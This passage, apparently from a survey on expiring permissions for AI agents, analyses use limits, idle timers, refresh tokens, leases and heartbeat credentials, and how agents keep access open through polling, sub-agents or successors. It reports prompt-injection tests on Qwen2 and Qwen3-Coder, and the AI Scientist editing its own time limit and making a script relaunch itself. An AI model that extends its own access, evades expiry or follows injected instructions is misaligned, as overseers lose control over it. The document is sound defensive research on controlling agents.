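South makes the argument without testing it, but Parakhin ran simulations. In one, an agent updating customer records makes 100 calls per tick, the unit of simulated time, and the issuer revokes its access at the start. With a credential that lasts 60 ticks, the agent makes 6,000 unauthorised calls. With one that allows 50 uses, it makes 50 and then has to return to the issuer, which refuses.

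These numbers follow directly from the formulas, so the simulation provides little evidence about real agents. A deadline of half a tick would also have stopped the agent after 50 calls. If an agent works at a known, steady speed *v*, a limit of *n* uses is equivalent to a deadline of *n*/*v*. The use limit helps when the issuer doesn't know the speed, or when someone hijacks the agent and makes it work faster.

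The use limit gave no advantage in another of Parakhin's simulations, in which ten much slower agents passed authority along a chain in a bank. The agents made an average of 32.3 unauthorised calls with a limit of 60 uses and 29.9 with a deadline of 120 ticks. The deadline did well partly because the revocation came at tick 100, when the credentials had only 20 ticks left.

The limit in these simulations applies separately to each permission, so several permissions can add up to more than *n* calls. The issuer also needs a shared count, because if two sub-agents hold copies of a ten-use token and two servers count independently, the token allows 20 uses.

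#### Choosing the number

A low limit on uses makes the agent return to the issuer often. Parakhin estimates that a limit of 50 adds a check to 2% of operations and a limit of 10 adds one to 10%. A high limit leaves many requests with unused calls. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the median request involved 2 tool calls, but one in ten involved at least 30 and one in a hundred at least 113. A limit of 113 on all tool calls would cover nearly every request but leave the median request with 111 unused calls.

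A use limit that suits one group of agents does not suit another. The coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected averaged 101.4 tool calls, while those in *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of agents that run on GitHub's servers, averaged 45.6. Status checks make the limit even harder to choose because they use up the allowance without advancing the task.

A limit on the number of uses can fail when an agent retries a request. *Always-On Agents* discusses agents that restart from a saved checkpoint. The language model may word its request slightly differently the second time, so the receiving service treats the repeat as a new request and accepts a permission that the agent has already used up. To prevent this, the issuer has to record each use somewhere that isn't rolled back when the agent is restored.

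Even a correct count limits only how many calls an agent makes. Parakhin acknowledges that a hijacked agent could choose the *n* most damaging operations available. With a shell tool, one call can run a script that sends thousands of requests.

#### When a use limit turns back into a time limit

A limit on uses in one layer of software may also not apply in the next. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a broker that carries out approved changes to cloud systems, such as adding a firewall rule that lets traffic through. Each approval works once and produces only one credential. But that credential is an ordinary temporary one from Amazon's cloud and may last 900 seconds, long enough for 450 calls at one every two seconds.

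The broker reduces the danger by restricting the credential to the approved operation on the approved firewall group and by never giving it to the agent. A single-use approval can therefore be safe even if the cloud provider offers only time limits, as long as the scope is so narrow that repeating the operation does no harm.

### When the permission and the task come apart

Time limits and use limits don't depend on whether the task is finished. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization decay" for valid authority becoming stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work proceeds. A token may outlast its task, or it may expire partway through and force the agent to request access again without a record of why it had access before.

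Of the coding requests that Zhu and colleagues logged, 99% took less than 44 minutes, so a one-hour credential issued at the start of each would almost always have outlasted the request. Longer tasks have the opposite problem. South gives the example of an agent that sets up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits over several days or weeks, for which credentials tied to one person's login session are far too short.

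A permission extended to cover the whole job may stop being appropriate before it expires. The user may change the instructions, or a document may become more sensitive after the agent receives permission to read it. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call that was valid as the first step may be invalid as the fiftieth. They recommend tracking the lifetimes of both the task and the token, the time of approval, the latest policy check, the state of the workflow, the number of uses and any revocation.

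Ending a permission when its task is complete is the most direct way to keep it from outlasting its purpose. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) adopts a model in which an agent's authorisation begins with a task and is valid only while the task lasts. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) combines a task record with a time limit. The record contains the task's status and a lease showing which runner (the program that executes the agent) currently owns the task. Before an agent can call a protected inventory tool, the system checks the caller, the tool, the task's scope and the lease. A runner that has lost its lease cannot use the tool, even if the task is unfinished.

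Ending a permission when a step is completed works only if completion is recorded reliably. If the agent reports its own progress, it can keep its access by never reporting that it has finished. A coding task may have tests that show whether it is finished, as in the PORTICO example, but a request to summarise some issues usually has none.

A permission that ends only when the whole task finishes also stays open after the agent has last used it. An agent that needs a customer file only in the first minute of a four-hour job can still read it until the job ends.

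### Measuring access that remains after use

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measured this leftover access. Their unit is the capability-step, meaning one capability that an agent could use during one step. A capability is permission to perform a particular operation on a particular resource with a particular tool. If *A*ₜ is the set of capabilities available at step *t*, and *P*ₜ is the set that the step needs, then capability-step exposure adds up the unneeded ones over the whole workflow:

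capability-step exposure = Σₜ |*A*ₜ \ *P*ₜ|

Stale-after-use exposure is the part of this total that comes from capabilities an earlier step needed but no current or later step needs. It excludes access the agent received too early and access it never needed.

An agent might need to read an object, change a configuration and send a message. The issuer can grant all three capabilities at the start, grant each when the agent needs it and leave it open, or grant each only for the step that needs it. The numbers in brackets show how many capabilities are available at each step but not needed for it.

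| Step | All at the start | On demand, then kept | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Read, configure, message (2) | Read (0) | Read (0) |
| Configure | Read, configure, message (2) | Read, configure (1) | Configure (0) |
| Message | Read, configure, message (2) | Read, configure, message (2) | Message (0) |
| Capability-step exposure | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Granting permissions on demand halves the exposure, but it removes only the access that came too early. Stale access is still 3 in both of the first two columns, because the read permission is left over at the second step and the read and configure permissions are left over at the third.

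#### Twelve workflows

Yu and colleagues then replayed 12 workflows from storage, communication and cloud operations, each with four to seven steps. They added a full-access regime, in which the agent holds every capability in the relevant domain. Software replayed the same fixed actions under each regime, without a language model. The table gives averages per workflow.

| Regime | Granted too early | Stale after use | Never needed | Total exposure | Capabilities still open at the end |
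|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 13 | 13 | 91.33 | 117.33 | 22.33 |
| All the task's capabilities at the start | 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 | 5.5 |
| On demand, then kept | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Step lease | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing full access with grants on demand cut total exposure by 89%, but exposure from access that an agent had finished using stayed the same. Task-based scoping aims for narrower and later grants, which do not reduce this stale exposure.

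The figures follow from the design of the workflows and would be the same for any agent. In a workflow of *T* steps that each need a different capability, keeping every grant produces *T*(*T* − 1)/2 stale capability-steps, which averages 13 across workflows of four, five, six and seven steps. The 91.33 figure depends on how many unneeded capabilities Yu and colleagues included in each domain.

#### A second email

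To test whether stale access could affect a real model's behavior, Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2 7B, a small open model, a simulated mail task. It had to read a message, draft a reply, send the approved reply and archive the original. In half of the 24 episodes, a delivery receipt that arrived after the model sent the approved reply contained an instruction to send a second email to an outside address.

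Qwen2 attempted the second email in all 12 of those episodes. The email went out in all 9 episodes under the three regimes that keep grants open. The step lease blocked it in the other 3 because the permission to send had ended when the sending step did. The model then archived the original message as planned, and completed the required actions in all 24 episodes.

The result shows that ending a permission can stop an attack that has already deceived the model. It can't be used to estimate how often this would happen, because Yu and colleagues tested one model on one task with one malicious instruction, and the three runs in each condition produced the same sequence of actions.

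#### What the step lease needs to know

The step lease scored zero because it relied on an oracle, a source that always identifies exactly which capability the current step needs. Yu and colleagues wrote that information into the workflows, so they present the step lease as an upper bound on what closing grants can achieve, not as a deployable system.

The workflows were also easy for the oracle to handle, because every step needed one capability, no workflow needed the same capability twice, and there were no retries or alternative branches. Under these conditions, a simpler rule of single-use grants issued on demand would have worked as well. Each grant would have closed after its only legitimate call, and the second email would have failed in the same way. Yu and colleagues did not test that combination.

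In practice, coding agents call the same few tools repeatedly. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, three tools accounted for more than 80% of each agent's calls. An agent may read a file, edit it, run a test that fails, and need to edit the same file again. An issuer that closed the permission after the first edit would have to reopen it moments later.

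## The keepalive problem: when an agent's own activity renews its access

An issuer can avoid reopening a permission every few moments by letting each use extend it, as a firewall does with a pinhole. The agent keeps its access while it works, and the permission expires after a period without use. But the agent chooses when to make tool calls, so under this rule it also controls when its access ends.

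### Twenty minutes of work, a day of access

Suppose a coding agent receives write access to one repository at 09:00. The grant has a five-minute idle timer and no deadline. The agent makes its last change at 09:20 and no longer needs write access. It still has to report whether the new code passes the build, the automatic process that compiles and tests it, so it checks the build's status every two minutes through the same grant. The build is stuck in a queue. Each check restarts the timer before it runs out, so at 09:00 the next morning the agent can still write to the repository.

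The agent needed access for 20 minutes and has now had it for 1,440. If the agent had stopped at 09:20, the grant would have closed at 09:25. Instead the agent made 710 status checks, none of which changed any code or broke any rule.

The spare write access matters because an attacker may be able to exploit it through text the agent reads. Suppose the reply to the 03:00 check contains an error message that an attacker has written to look like an instruction. The agent reads it while holding write access that it has not needed for 17 hours and 40 minutes. If the agent had made its status checks through a separate read-only grant, the write access would have lapsed at 09:25, and the attacker could not have used it to change the code.

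### What an idle timer guarantees

As before, let *t*₀ be the time the issuer makes the grant and *I* the length of the idle timer. Let *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on be the times at which the agent uses the grant, and set *u*₀ = *t*₀. The grant closes at

*u*ₖ + *I*, for the first *k* such that *u*ₖ₊₁ − *u*ₖ ≥ *I*

where the gap after the agent's final call counts as infinite. If every gap is shorter than *I*, there is no such *k* and the grant never closes. This is the keepalive problem: an agent that acts at intervals shorter than the idle timer keeps its grant for ever, whether or not it still needs it.

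The timer guarantees that a grant closes within *I* of its last use. If an agent stops using a grant as soon as it no longer needs it, the excess access therefore lasts at most *I*. If the agent keeps using the grant, the excess has no upper limit, because the formula doesn't depend on when the need ended.

With a five-minute timer, an agent needs only about 288 calls to keep a grant open for a day. The coding agents in the logs of Zhu and colleagues normally make that many calls in less than two hours.

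Shortening the timer is only a partial fix. A one-minute timer would have closed the grant in the example at 09:21, but an agent that checks every 30 seconds would keep its access. The shorter timer would also interrupt more of the waiting agents described in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*. Those agents may have stopped to ask for a person's approval, so the timer could interrupt safer behavior without affecting agents that poll continuously.

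### When activity is good evidence of need

An idle timer relies on an inference from recent use to continuing need. The strength of that inference depends on how much more likely recent use is when the need continues than when it has ended:

P(recent use | need continues) / P(recent use | need has ended)

For a person on a bank's website, this ratio is high, because few people keep clicking after they have finished. The agent in the example checks the build every two minutes whether or not it still needs to write, so both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and the issuer learns nothing from the activity. The ratio can fall below 1 if agents tend to be inactive while they wait for approval and to poll after they finish.

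The inference also works well when the issuer mainly wants to know whether the holder has disappeared. *Isabelle Pool Server* (2026) describes a service that lends running copies of Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to agents and to systems that train them. Each session belongs to one client for the length of its lease. Leases expire and the server reclaims idle sessions, so a client that crashes does not hold its session indefinitely. A client that kept its session busy for no reason would mostly waste memory. It never sees a file on the server, so extra time gives it little to misuse.

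The inference fails when the party that benefits from keeping the grant also produces the evidence that the grant is needed. Firewall designers met a version of this problem. Audet and Jennings warned that an outsider could use incoming traffic to keep a pinhole open. With an agent, the untrusted party is inside, so the issuer has reason to doubt the agent's own calls.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a general rule for evidence from within a session, such as accuracy, task success or an incident record. This evidence may support a decision about whether an agent is reliable, but a claim about security also needs outside support, such as an independent audit, an authorised countersignature or an evaluation that the agent cannot run on itself. A tool call comes entirely from within the session, so under this rule it could not justify an extension by itself.

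Idle timers can still be useful for agents. If the agent in the example had only been able to read the build's status, a day of unnecessary access would probably have done little harm. An idle timer alone is reasonable for a grant like that, but much less so for one that lets the agent change code, send messages or spend money.

### How agents renew their own access

Self-renewal occurs when an agent's own action extends its grant, without a new decision by anyone else. The status checks in the example are one form. Agents can also extend grants that have no idle timer, and often the software around the language model extends access without the model choosing to.

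#### Ordinary use

If any call restarts the expiry timer, the agent renews its access just by working. Two details of the issuer's design affect how easily this happens.

One is whether using one permission can extend another. In the example, reading the build's status extended the permission to write. With a separate timer for each operation, the reads would have extended only read permission, and write permission would have expired at 09:25. Separate timers protect against accidental renewal, but an agent that made a trivial change every four minutes would still keep its write access.

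Another question is whether a refused call counts as use. The IETF decided in 2016 that a packet rejected by a firewall's policy should not restart the timer. Likewise, an agent that keeps attempting something outside its scope should not extend its grant through the refused calls. Calls that fail for other reasons are less clear-cut, because the agent may still need a tool that is temporarily down.

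#### Refresh tokens

OAuth 2.0 is the usual standard for letting a program use a service on a person's behalf, as when an agent reads its user's calendar. Once the user consents, an authorisation server gives the program an access token, which it presents with each call, and often a refresh token. When the access token expires, the program sends the refresh token to the authorisation server and receives a new access token, without prompting the user. The program can therefore keep its access for months even if each access token expires after five minutes.

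Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues (2025) set out the IETF's current security advice on refresh tokens in RFC 9700, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*. They favour refresh tokens partly because access tokens can then be short-lived, which limits the damage if one leaks. But the refresh token becomes the more attractive target, since it represents everything the user allowed the program to do.

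Most of the advice therefore concerns theft. The server must bind each refresh token to the scope and services that the user consented to. For public clients, which are programs that cannot store a secret securely, it must also either tie the token cryptographically to one copy of the program or rotate tokens. Under rotation, every refresh returns a new refresh token and invalidates the previous one. If a thief copies a token and both the thief and the legitimate program keep using it, one of them will eventually present an invalidated token. The server cannot tell which one is the thief, so it revokes the active token, and the legitimate program has to obtain a new grant.

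These measures detect a second holder of the token, but an agent that refreshes its own token passes every check. Lodderstedt and colleagues advise that refresh tokens "SHOULD expire if the client has been inactive for some time". A client is inactive if it has not used the token to obtain new access tokens for a period set by the authorisation server. This is an idle timer, and each refresh restarts it.

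Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, points out that the original OAuth 2.0 standard has no binding rule on whether refresh tokens expire. This IETF draft separates two time limits. The refresh-token timeout is the longest time a program may hold a refresh token without exchanging it. The authorisation expiry is when the user's permission ends. Under this scheme, a refresh token can produce new access tokens while the user's permission lasts, but it cannot renew that permission.

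Watson gives the example of a server that requires a refresh at least every seven days and a user who grants access for ten days. The table uses this example and adds a final column for a user who sets no end date.

| Day | What the program does | Timeout when access ends on day 10 | Authorisation left | Timeout when access has no end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Receives its first refresh token | 7 days | 10 days | 7 days |
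| 2 | Refreshes | 7 days | 8 days | 7 days |
| 7 | Refreshes | 3 days | 3 days | 7 days |
| 10 | Tries to refresh | Refused | None | 7 days |

The draft allows a server to omit the authorisation expiry, in which case the user's permission has no fixed end and a program that refreshes every six days would keep its access indefinitely. In Watson's example, a program that left its first token unused for eight days would lose access with two days of authorisation left. The timeout therefore removes unused tokens, as intended, but only the authorisation expiry ends an active program's access.

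Shorter-lived access tokens do not change this. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) considers giving agents tokens that last about five minutes and must be refreshed when they expire. If the user has revoked the agent's access, the refresh fails, so a revocation takes effect within about five minutes. The paper presents this as one of several designs and notes that the repeated refreshes slow the agent down.

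The design works when somebody revokes the access, but nobody did in the running example. The agent would have used about 288 tokens over the day, and every refresh after 09:20 would have succeeded for the same reason as the earlier ones.

#### New requests that a policy approves automatically

An agent can also keep its access after a grant expires on time by requesting another. Twenty-four consecutive one-hour grants give it a day of access. If the issuer checks only the agent's identity and the access requested, it will make the same decision at 03:00 as at 09:00, since neither has changed.

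Auth0's *Token Vault Privileged Worker* describes a commercial service for agents that work when no user is signed in, such as one that closes the books on a batch of invoices overnight. Auth0, which sells login and access-control software, offers the service to early customers. The agent proves its identity with a private key or a certificate, then sends a signed request that names itself, the user it is acting for and the connection it needs, such as the user's Gmail account. Auth0 checks the signature and a set of rules, then returns a new short-lived access token but keeps the refresh token.

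Auth0's rules are fairly strict about theft and scope. One worker credential can cover at most five connections and 20 scopes, and a customer can restrict it to known network addresses. Every request carries a single-use ID, and Auth0 blocks the request if it cannot check that ID. This is safer than the workaround Auth0 wants to replace, in which developers keep their own database of refresh tokens and a single leak can expose every user.

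But Auth0 lists no safeguard that limits how many tokens an agent may request, or for how many days it may keep requesting them. Each request must state a business purpose, which the requesting side supplies and Auth0 logs for later review. The agent in the running example could truthfully state "checking the build" all night. The log would help an investigator afterwards, but the agent would have kept its access in the meantime.

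Automatic approval can also come from a person's earlier answer. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) studies residual authority, its term for a user's consent outlasting the context that justified it. The researchers reconstructed the authorisation rules of eight production agents and tested replays of old authority on three agent systems. They found that legitimately acquired authority could remain exploitable after the context had changed. Matching requests more finely reduced the exposure but did not eliminate it, because time still passed between the consent and the action.

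Short grants can make this kind of approval more common. Surapani and colleagues warn that asking for authorisation too often causes fatigue and leads people to choose broad options such as "remember my approval". An issuer that shortens its grants from a day to ten minutes may therefore end up with a standing approval that renews all of them, and the agent would keep its access for longer than before.

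#### Scheduled wake-ups, polling and retries

Much of an agent's traffic comes from ordinary code around the language model. That code may wake the agent on a schedule, check whether a process has finished or retry a failed request. It may also renew leases, even when the agent has no work to do.

*Nexus* (2026), by Nexilume Research, describes a platform for running agents in the cloud or on small devices such as routers. Each agent on a router registers the operations it offers under a lease, and other programs can reach the agent only while the lease is valid. A software library renews the lease automatically.

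The researchers left two agents without commands for two hours. One ran on a router's operating system and the other in the cloud. Each had already completed a test workflow that involved reading a file, observing an Android screen and writing a result. Normal maintenance traffic continued while the agents waited, and the researchers recorded route renewals at 60 distinct times. Both agents then completed a new workflow.

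This is the desired result for Nexus, because an agent that customers can call should stay reachable between jobs. The leases remove agents that have stopped running, as designed. In a separate test with five-second leases, routes that the software renewed every two seconds remained available in all 240 observations, and routes it stopped renewing disappeared after just over five seconds.

The leases cover only whether callers can reach an agent. Nexus handles permission to act on a computer or phone separately, and the researchers renewed the caller's authentication before each new job. The two-hour test therefore shows that a lease can keep renewing while the agent does nothing, but not that an agent kept a permission it should have lost. If an operator had tied a permission to the same signal, that permission would also have lasted the full two hours.

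In another Nexus test, the researchers restarted the routing software, which erased the agents' registrations. With automatic re-registration turned off, none of the six agents became reachable again within 30 seconds. With it turned on, all six did, and the first successful call came between 0.08 and 0.70 seconds after the restart command had finished. This is useful for a service that should recover from crashes. If permissions worked the same way, an operator who cleared the issuer's records to cut off an agent might succeed for less than a second, unless the issuer also kept a separate list of agents to refuse.

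Subscriptions can work similarly. *Agent Transfer Protocol* (2026), a design for messages between agents, lets an agent subscribe to another agent's events for 3,600 seconds by default. The publisher's server checks that the subscription is still valid before delivering each event. The subscriber renews with the same identifier, so 24 renewals are enough for a day of events. The publisher's server also sends a heartbeat, a signal that it is still running, every 60 seconds. The subscriber's server records these heartbeats without placing them in the agent's inbox, so they continue without the agent's attention.

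#### Sub-agents and successors

An agent may delegate some of its work to sub-agents, or a successor may take over when it stops. An agent forms a lineage with the sub-agents and successors that derive their access from it. The members of a lineage can jointly keep a grant open even if none of them could do so alone.

Suppose three sub-agents share a grant with a five-minute idle timer, and each makes one call every 12 minutes. Any one of them alone would lose the grant between calls. But if their calls fall four minutes apart, the timer never reaches five minutes and the grant stays open. Giving each sub-agent its own timer would fix this, although the parent could still keep access by starting a new sub-agent before the old one's timer ran out.

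Succession is often deliberate and useful. Nexus keeps a record of each job that remains available if the process running the job fails, so a replacement can continue without repeating finished work. But the replacement may differ from the agent the user approved. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* examines whether an old authorisation remains valid after a change to the model, its surrounding software, its memory, its sub-agents or the phase of the task.

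If a session has full access throughout, every such change goes unchecked. The paper's alternative, state-bound authorisation, accepts only changes that suit the task and caps authority at a level that nothing observed during the run can raise. This deals with a successor that is no longer the agent the user approved. An exact copy would not present that problem, but its calls would still restart an idle timer, just as its predecessor's did.

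### Why measuring progress does not solve the problem

An issuer might try to avoid the keepalive problem by looking for signs of useful work. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a draft proposal for how agents can report their condition to a monitoring server, shows how hard it is to get such signs from the agent. The protocol does not grant permissions, but an operator could easily be tempted to use its status signals to decide when a permission should end.

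Under the draft, each agent declares how often it will send a heartbeat, at an interval between 1 and 300 seconds. If the server receives no heartbeat for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent as unreachable. Any other event that the agent sends also counts as a heartbeat, but events that other components send about it do not. At the longest interval, an agent can avoid being marked unreachable by sending one message about every 12 minutes. An unreachable agent returns to normal as soon as it sends another event.

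Gosmar and colleagues recognise that a heartbeat shows only that a program is running. An agent may send heartbeats from one part of its code while another part is stuck. They therefore add an optional progress counter, which the agent must increase whenever it completes a step of work. If the agent has a task under way and the counter stays the same for too long, the server marks the agent as stalled.

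This would catch a frozen agent, but not the agent in the running example. A step of work can be a model call, a tool call or a message, so each check of the build would raise the counter, and the agent would appear to have made steady progress all night. A stricter definition of progress might exclude status checks, but the agent would still report its own progress. The agent also declares how long the server should wait before calling it stalled.

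A compromised agent can send valid heartbeats and false reports indefinitely, and Gosmar and colleagues conclude that no liveness mechanism alone can detect the compromise. Their draft also lets supervisors and other components report on the agent, and some of those reports override the agent's own.

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* makes a more useful suggestion for an issuer. It recommends that the software running an agent distinguish "waiting" from "running" and "finished", and report what the agent is waiting for, if known. This is meant to save computing resources, but an issuer could use the same information. In the running example, the software would report that the agent was waiting for a build, and the issuer could suspend write access until the build produced a result. This would work only if the agent could not alter the reporting software.

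### Accident, attack and intent

An agent can renew its own access without wanting to keep it, or even representing that it has it. In the running example, access is renewed because the agent polls every two minutes and the timer runs for five. The developer who chose the polling interval may never have seen the timer. This kind of unintended renewal is probably the most common, although none of the studies above measures how common it is. It is also the easiest to fix, either by using separate timers for reading and writing or by having the build system notify the agent when a build finishes.

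An injected instruction can produce the same traffic. A web page or a log might tell the agent to check something regularly, and the agent might comply because the request looks like part of its task. The attacker would be trying to keep the access open, even though the agent had no such aim. Separate timers offer less protection in this case, since an attacker who can prompt the agent to read every few minutes may also be able to prompt it to write.

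An agent could also extend its access deliberately, because it has worked out that it would otherwise lose it. A well-known early case involved the AI Scientist, a system that ran machine-learning experiments and wrote papers about them. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, presented it in 2024. In one run, the experiments reached the time limit that the researchers had set, and the system tried to edit the code to lengthen the limit instead of making the code faster. In another run, it changed a script so that the script kept launching itself, which resembles the way a successor can carry on an agent's work.

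The limit in that case governed how long an experiment could run, not how long the system kept a permission. A longer limit would have helped the system finish its experiment, which is enough to explain the attempt, so the case does not suggest a general desire for more time or power. This explanation is not very reassuring, because almost any task gives an agent the same reason to keep its access until the task is done. The system could attempt the change because the limit was in code it could edit. An idle timer gives an agent similar control without any editing, since ordinary calls postpone the end of its access.

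An issuer that sees one call every two minutes usually cannot tell which of these causes is behind it. The operator's response depends on the cause. If the polling is accidental, the operator should change the software. If an injected instruction is responsible, the operator should isolate the agent and examine what it has read. If the agent is extending its access deliberately, the operator should look more closely at the model. The issuer can close the grant on time without knowing the cause, provided that the agent's own calls cannot postpone the closing.

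## Renewal that depends on a signal from outside the agent

An issuer can let an agent ask for more time but extend its grant only on receiving a signal the agent does not control, so that the agent's own calls cannot postpone the end of its access. The signal might be a test result, a message from the program that started the agent, or a report on the machine the agent runs on. In the running example, the agent finishes its changes at 09:20 and then polls a stuck build all night. A useful signal would stop at about 09:20, but several of the signals researchers have built would keep arriving until morning.

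### Who renewed the first leases

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property, in this case files, for a limited time. A workstation that reads a file from a server keeps a copy to avoid fetching it again, but the copy becomes outdated if somebody changes the original. The server therefore gives the workstation a lease on the file for, say, ten seconds, and during that time it lets nobody change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation has crashed, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change, so the crash delays other users by at most ten seconds.

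Using file-access data from their V system, Gray and Cheriton calculated that a ten-second lease would keep the server's load within 5% of the load under an unlimited one.

The holder of a lease normally renews it. A workstation may request an extension at any time, but Gray and Cheriton note that one that requests extensions early will keep doing so while idle, which adds traffic and needlessly delays other users. Their design tolerates crashes and lost messages, but it assumes that machines do not have certain "Byzantine" failures, in which they behave arbitrarily or send false messages. An agent following a planted instruction may fail in both ways.

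Gray and Cheriton also describe a variant in which the holder does not request renewal. Nearly every workstation reads the system's standard commands and libraries, and people seldom change them, so the server periodically broadcasts a lease extension for these files to all workstations. When somebody wants to replace a file, the server leaves it out of the next broadcast and waits for the existing leases to expire.

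This variant was meant to save messages, but it would also suit an issuer that distrusts the holder, because the holder can do nothing to lengthen its lease. The server could easily tell when to stop renewing, since a request to change the file was its signal. An issuer of agent permissions needs a different signal for when to stop.

### Events that the agent cannot write

PORTICO, Santos-Grueiro's monitor for coding agents, takes its events from the task. It compiles the task's contract into the agent's initial access, the rules for granting more, the events that close each extra grant, and prohibitions that always apply.

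When the agent asks for a second source file, its request can only select a rule already in the contract. If the rule matches the file, the operation and the current phase of the task, the file's handles appear among the agent's options at its next turn. Each time the agent uses a handle, PORTICO checks in its own records that the handle belongs to this task, grant, file and operation. When a closing event arrives, PORTICO removes the handles before the agent's next turn, so the agent cannot open the file even if it remembers the file's name.

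Whether an event can change a grant depends on where the event comes from.

| Event | Source | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of why the agent needs access | The model's text | Nothing |
| A request for access | The agent, in a fixed format | Select a rule for PORTICO to evaluate |
| A test result | A process that PORTICO launched | Close a grant |
| The end of a subgoal or phase | The software that runs the workflow | Close a grant |
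| Approval or withdrawal by a person | An authenticated interface | Open or close a grant |
| The words "subgoal complete" | The model's text | Nothing |

After a grant has closed, PORTICO reopens it only after a fresh trusted event, such as a new phase or a person's approval. It therefore refuses the repeated requests that an issuer checking only identity and scope would keep approving.

#### Ten attempts at reuse

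To test closure separately, Santos-Grueiro built a second version of PORTICO that made the same grants at the same turns but never closed them. In ten runs, both versions let the agent complete its task, and neither let it do anything the contract forbade. The agent then tried to reread the file after the closing event. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, and the second version allowed all ten.

In six other cases, the open model Qwen3-Coder 30B used a handle once and then received a malicious instruction to use it again. The instructions involved writing files, tampering with version-control data and contacting outside machines. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, while the other version carried them all out.

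Closing grants did not reduce the success rate in the ten runs. This is more informative than the reuse result, since a system that never closes grants was bound to allow the reuse. Closing grants did reduce the success rate when Santos-Grueiro ran 42 combinations of a contract and a model on real software projects. PORTICO completed 31, and the version without revocation completed all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the difference to contracts that closed grants too early or provided no trusted way to reopen them, and to agents that did not ask for a new grant. The study did not measure how long contracts take to write, or whether two people would write the same one.

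#### When the closing event never comes

In the running example, how long the agent keeps write access depends on the closing event specified in the contract. If write access closes when the workflow software moves the task from editing to checking, it ends at 09:20, and the agent can still poll the build through a read-only handle. If write access closes only when the build passes, it stays open all night because the build is stuck in a queue.

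If a grant stays open until an event closes it, a missing event can keep it open as effectively as a keepalive. It is safer to let the grant lapse unless an event renews it, because a lost or late event then delays the agent but leaves no access open.

The agent may also be able to influence an event it cannot forge. PORTICO launches the tests itself, so the agent cannot invent a result, but the tests run on the agent's code. If a grant closed only when the tests passed, an agent could keep it by leaving its code broken. Santos-Grueiro's example contract also lets the agent edit one of the test files. However, the contract also lists the end of the subgoal and the end of the phase as closing events, and these do not depend on the code.

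*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* gives a stricter test for such signals. The issuer considers everything an agent could do with its current access, including actions a well-behaved agent would never choose, and checks whether any of those actions would produce the evidence needed for more access. If so, the issuer must assume the agent can gain that access and repeat the test with it included. The process stops only at evidence the agent cannot produce, such as a calendar date or a person's countersignature.

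By this test, removing permissions an agent has not used lately does not lower the maximum access it could obtain, because the agent can regain them by repeating the behaviour that earned them. Removing them still reduces the access the agent typically holds.

### A heartbeat from the parent

An agent often works for a parent agent that has divided a job among several sub-agents. The parent's continued presence is an obvious outside signal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how, without this signal, sub-agents can keep running, invisible and ungoverned, after an operator terminates their parent. It recommends that interrupting the parent also interrupt its sub-agents. However, a stop message can fail to arrive, and a hijacked sub-agent can ignore it.

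*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) is motivated by the example of a coding assistant with 50 sub-agents, each holding a one-hour token that lets it change a company's code. If the operator stops the assistant, the sub-agents can keep pushing changes until their tokens expire. The paper proposes a protocol in which a sub-agent must also have a recent heartbeat signed by its parent, so no stop message is needed. In the status protocol of Gosmar and colleagues, by contrast, each agent sends heartbeats about itself.

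The protocol has four phases:

1. **Provisioning.** The parent derives a key for the sub-agent and issues a credential tied to the parent's own heartbeat key. The services that the sub-agent will call store the public half of the heartbeat key, which lets them check the parent's signature but not forge it.
2. **Heartbeats.** The protocol divides time into numbered intervals, for example of ten seconds. In each interval the parent signs a short message containing the current number and sends it to its sub-agents.
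3. **Authentication.** When the sub-agent calls a service, the service sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs this number together with its latest heartbeat.
4. **Verification.** The service checks the heartbeat's age, the parent's signature, the link between the credential and the parent, and the sub-agent's signature. For this it needs only the stored key and its own clock, so it does not have to contact the parent or a central server.

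If an operator stops the parent, no new heartbeats appear, and the sub-agents lose access once the last one is too old. Nobody has to reach the sub-agents or rely on their cooperation.

#### The 40-second bound

Let *W* be the freshness window, *h* the heartbeat interval and *ε* the largest clock error between the parent and the service. After the parent stops, a sub-agent can keep its access for at most

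*W* + *h* + *ε*

Deochake recommends an interval of 10 seconds. With a 30-second window, the worst case is 40 seconds, or 41 if the clocks may differ by one second.

The sum includes the interval because a heartbeat carries only its interval's number, not the exact time. Suppose the parent stops at 09:20:00, just after signing the heartbeat for the interval that begins then. A service accepts that heartbeat during the same interval and the next three, so access ends 40 seconds later, at 09:20:40. If the parent stops at 09:20:09 instead, its last heartbeat has the same number, so access still ends at 09:20:40, 31 seconds after the parent stops.

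Clock errors matter most when a service's clock is behind, because old heartbeats then look recent. In Deochake's test, a service whose clock was 30 seconds behind accepted a heartbeat for up to 70 seconds after the parent stopped.

The protocol also cuts off legitimate agents if their heartbeats do not arrive. In a simulation that lost 10% of heartbeats at random, services wrongly refused only 0.15% of attempts, because a sub-agent had to miss several heartbeats in a row before it lost access. A long network failure would freeze every sub-agent after about 40 seconds. For planned disconnections, Deochake suggests that the parent sign some heartbeats in advance. A sub-agent with an hour's supply could then keep its access for about an hour after the parent stops, so Deochake advises limiting the supply to a small multiple of the freshness window.

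#### Tests with GPT-4o-mini

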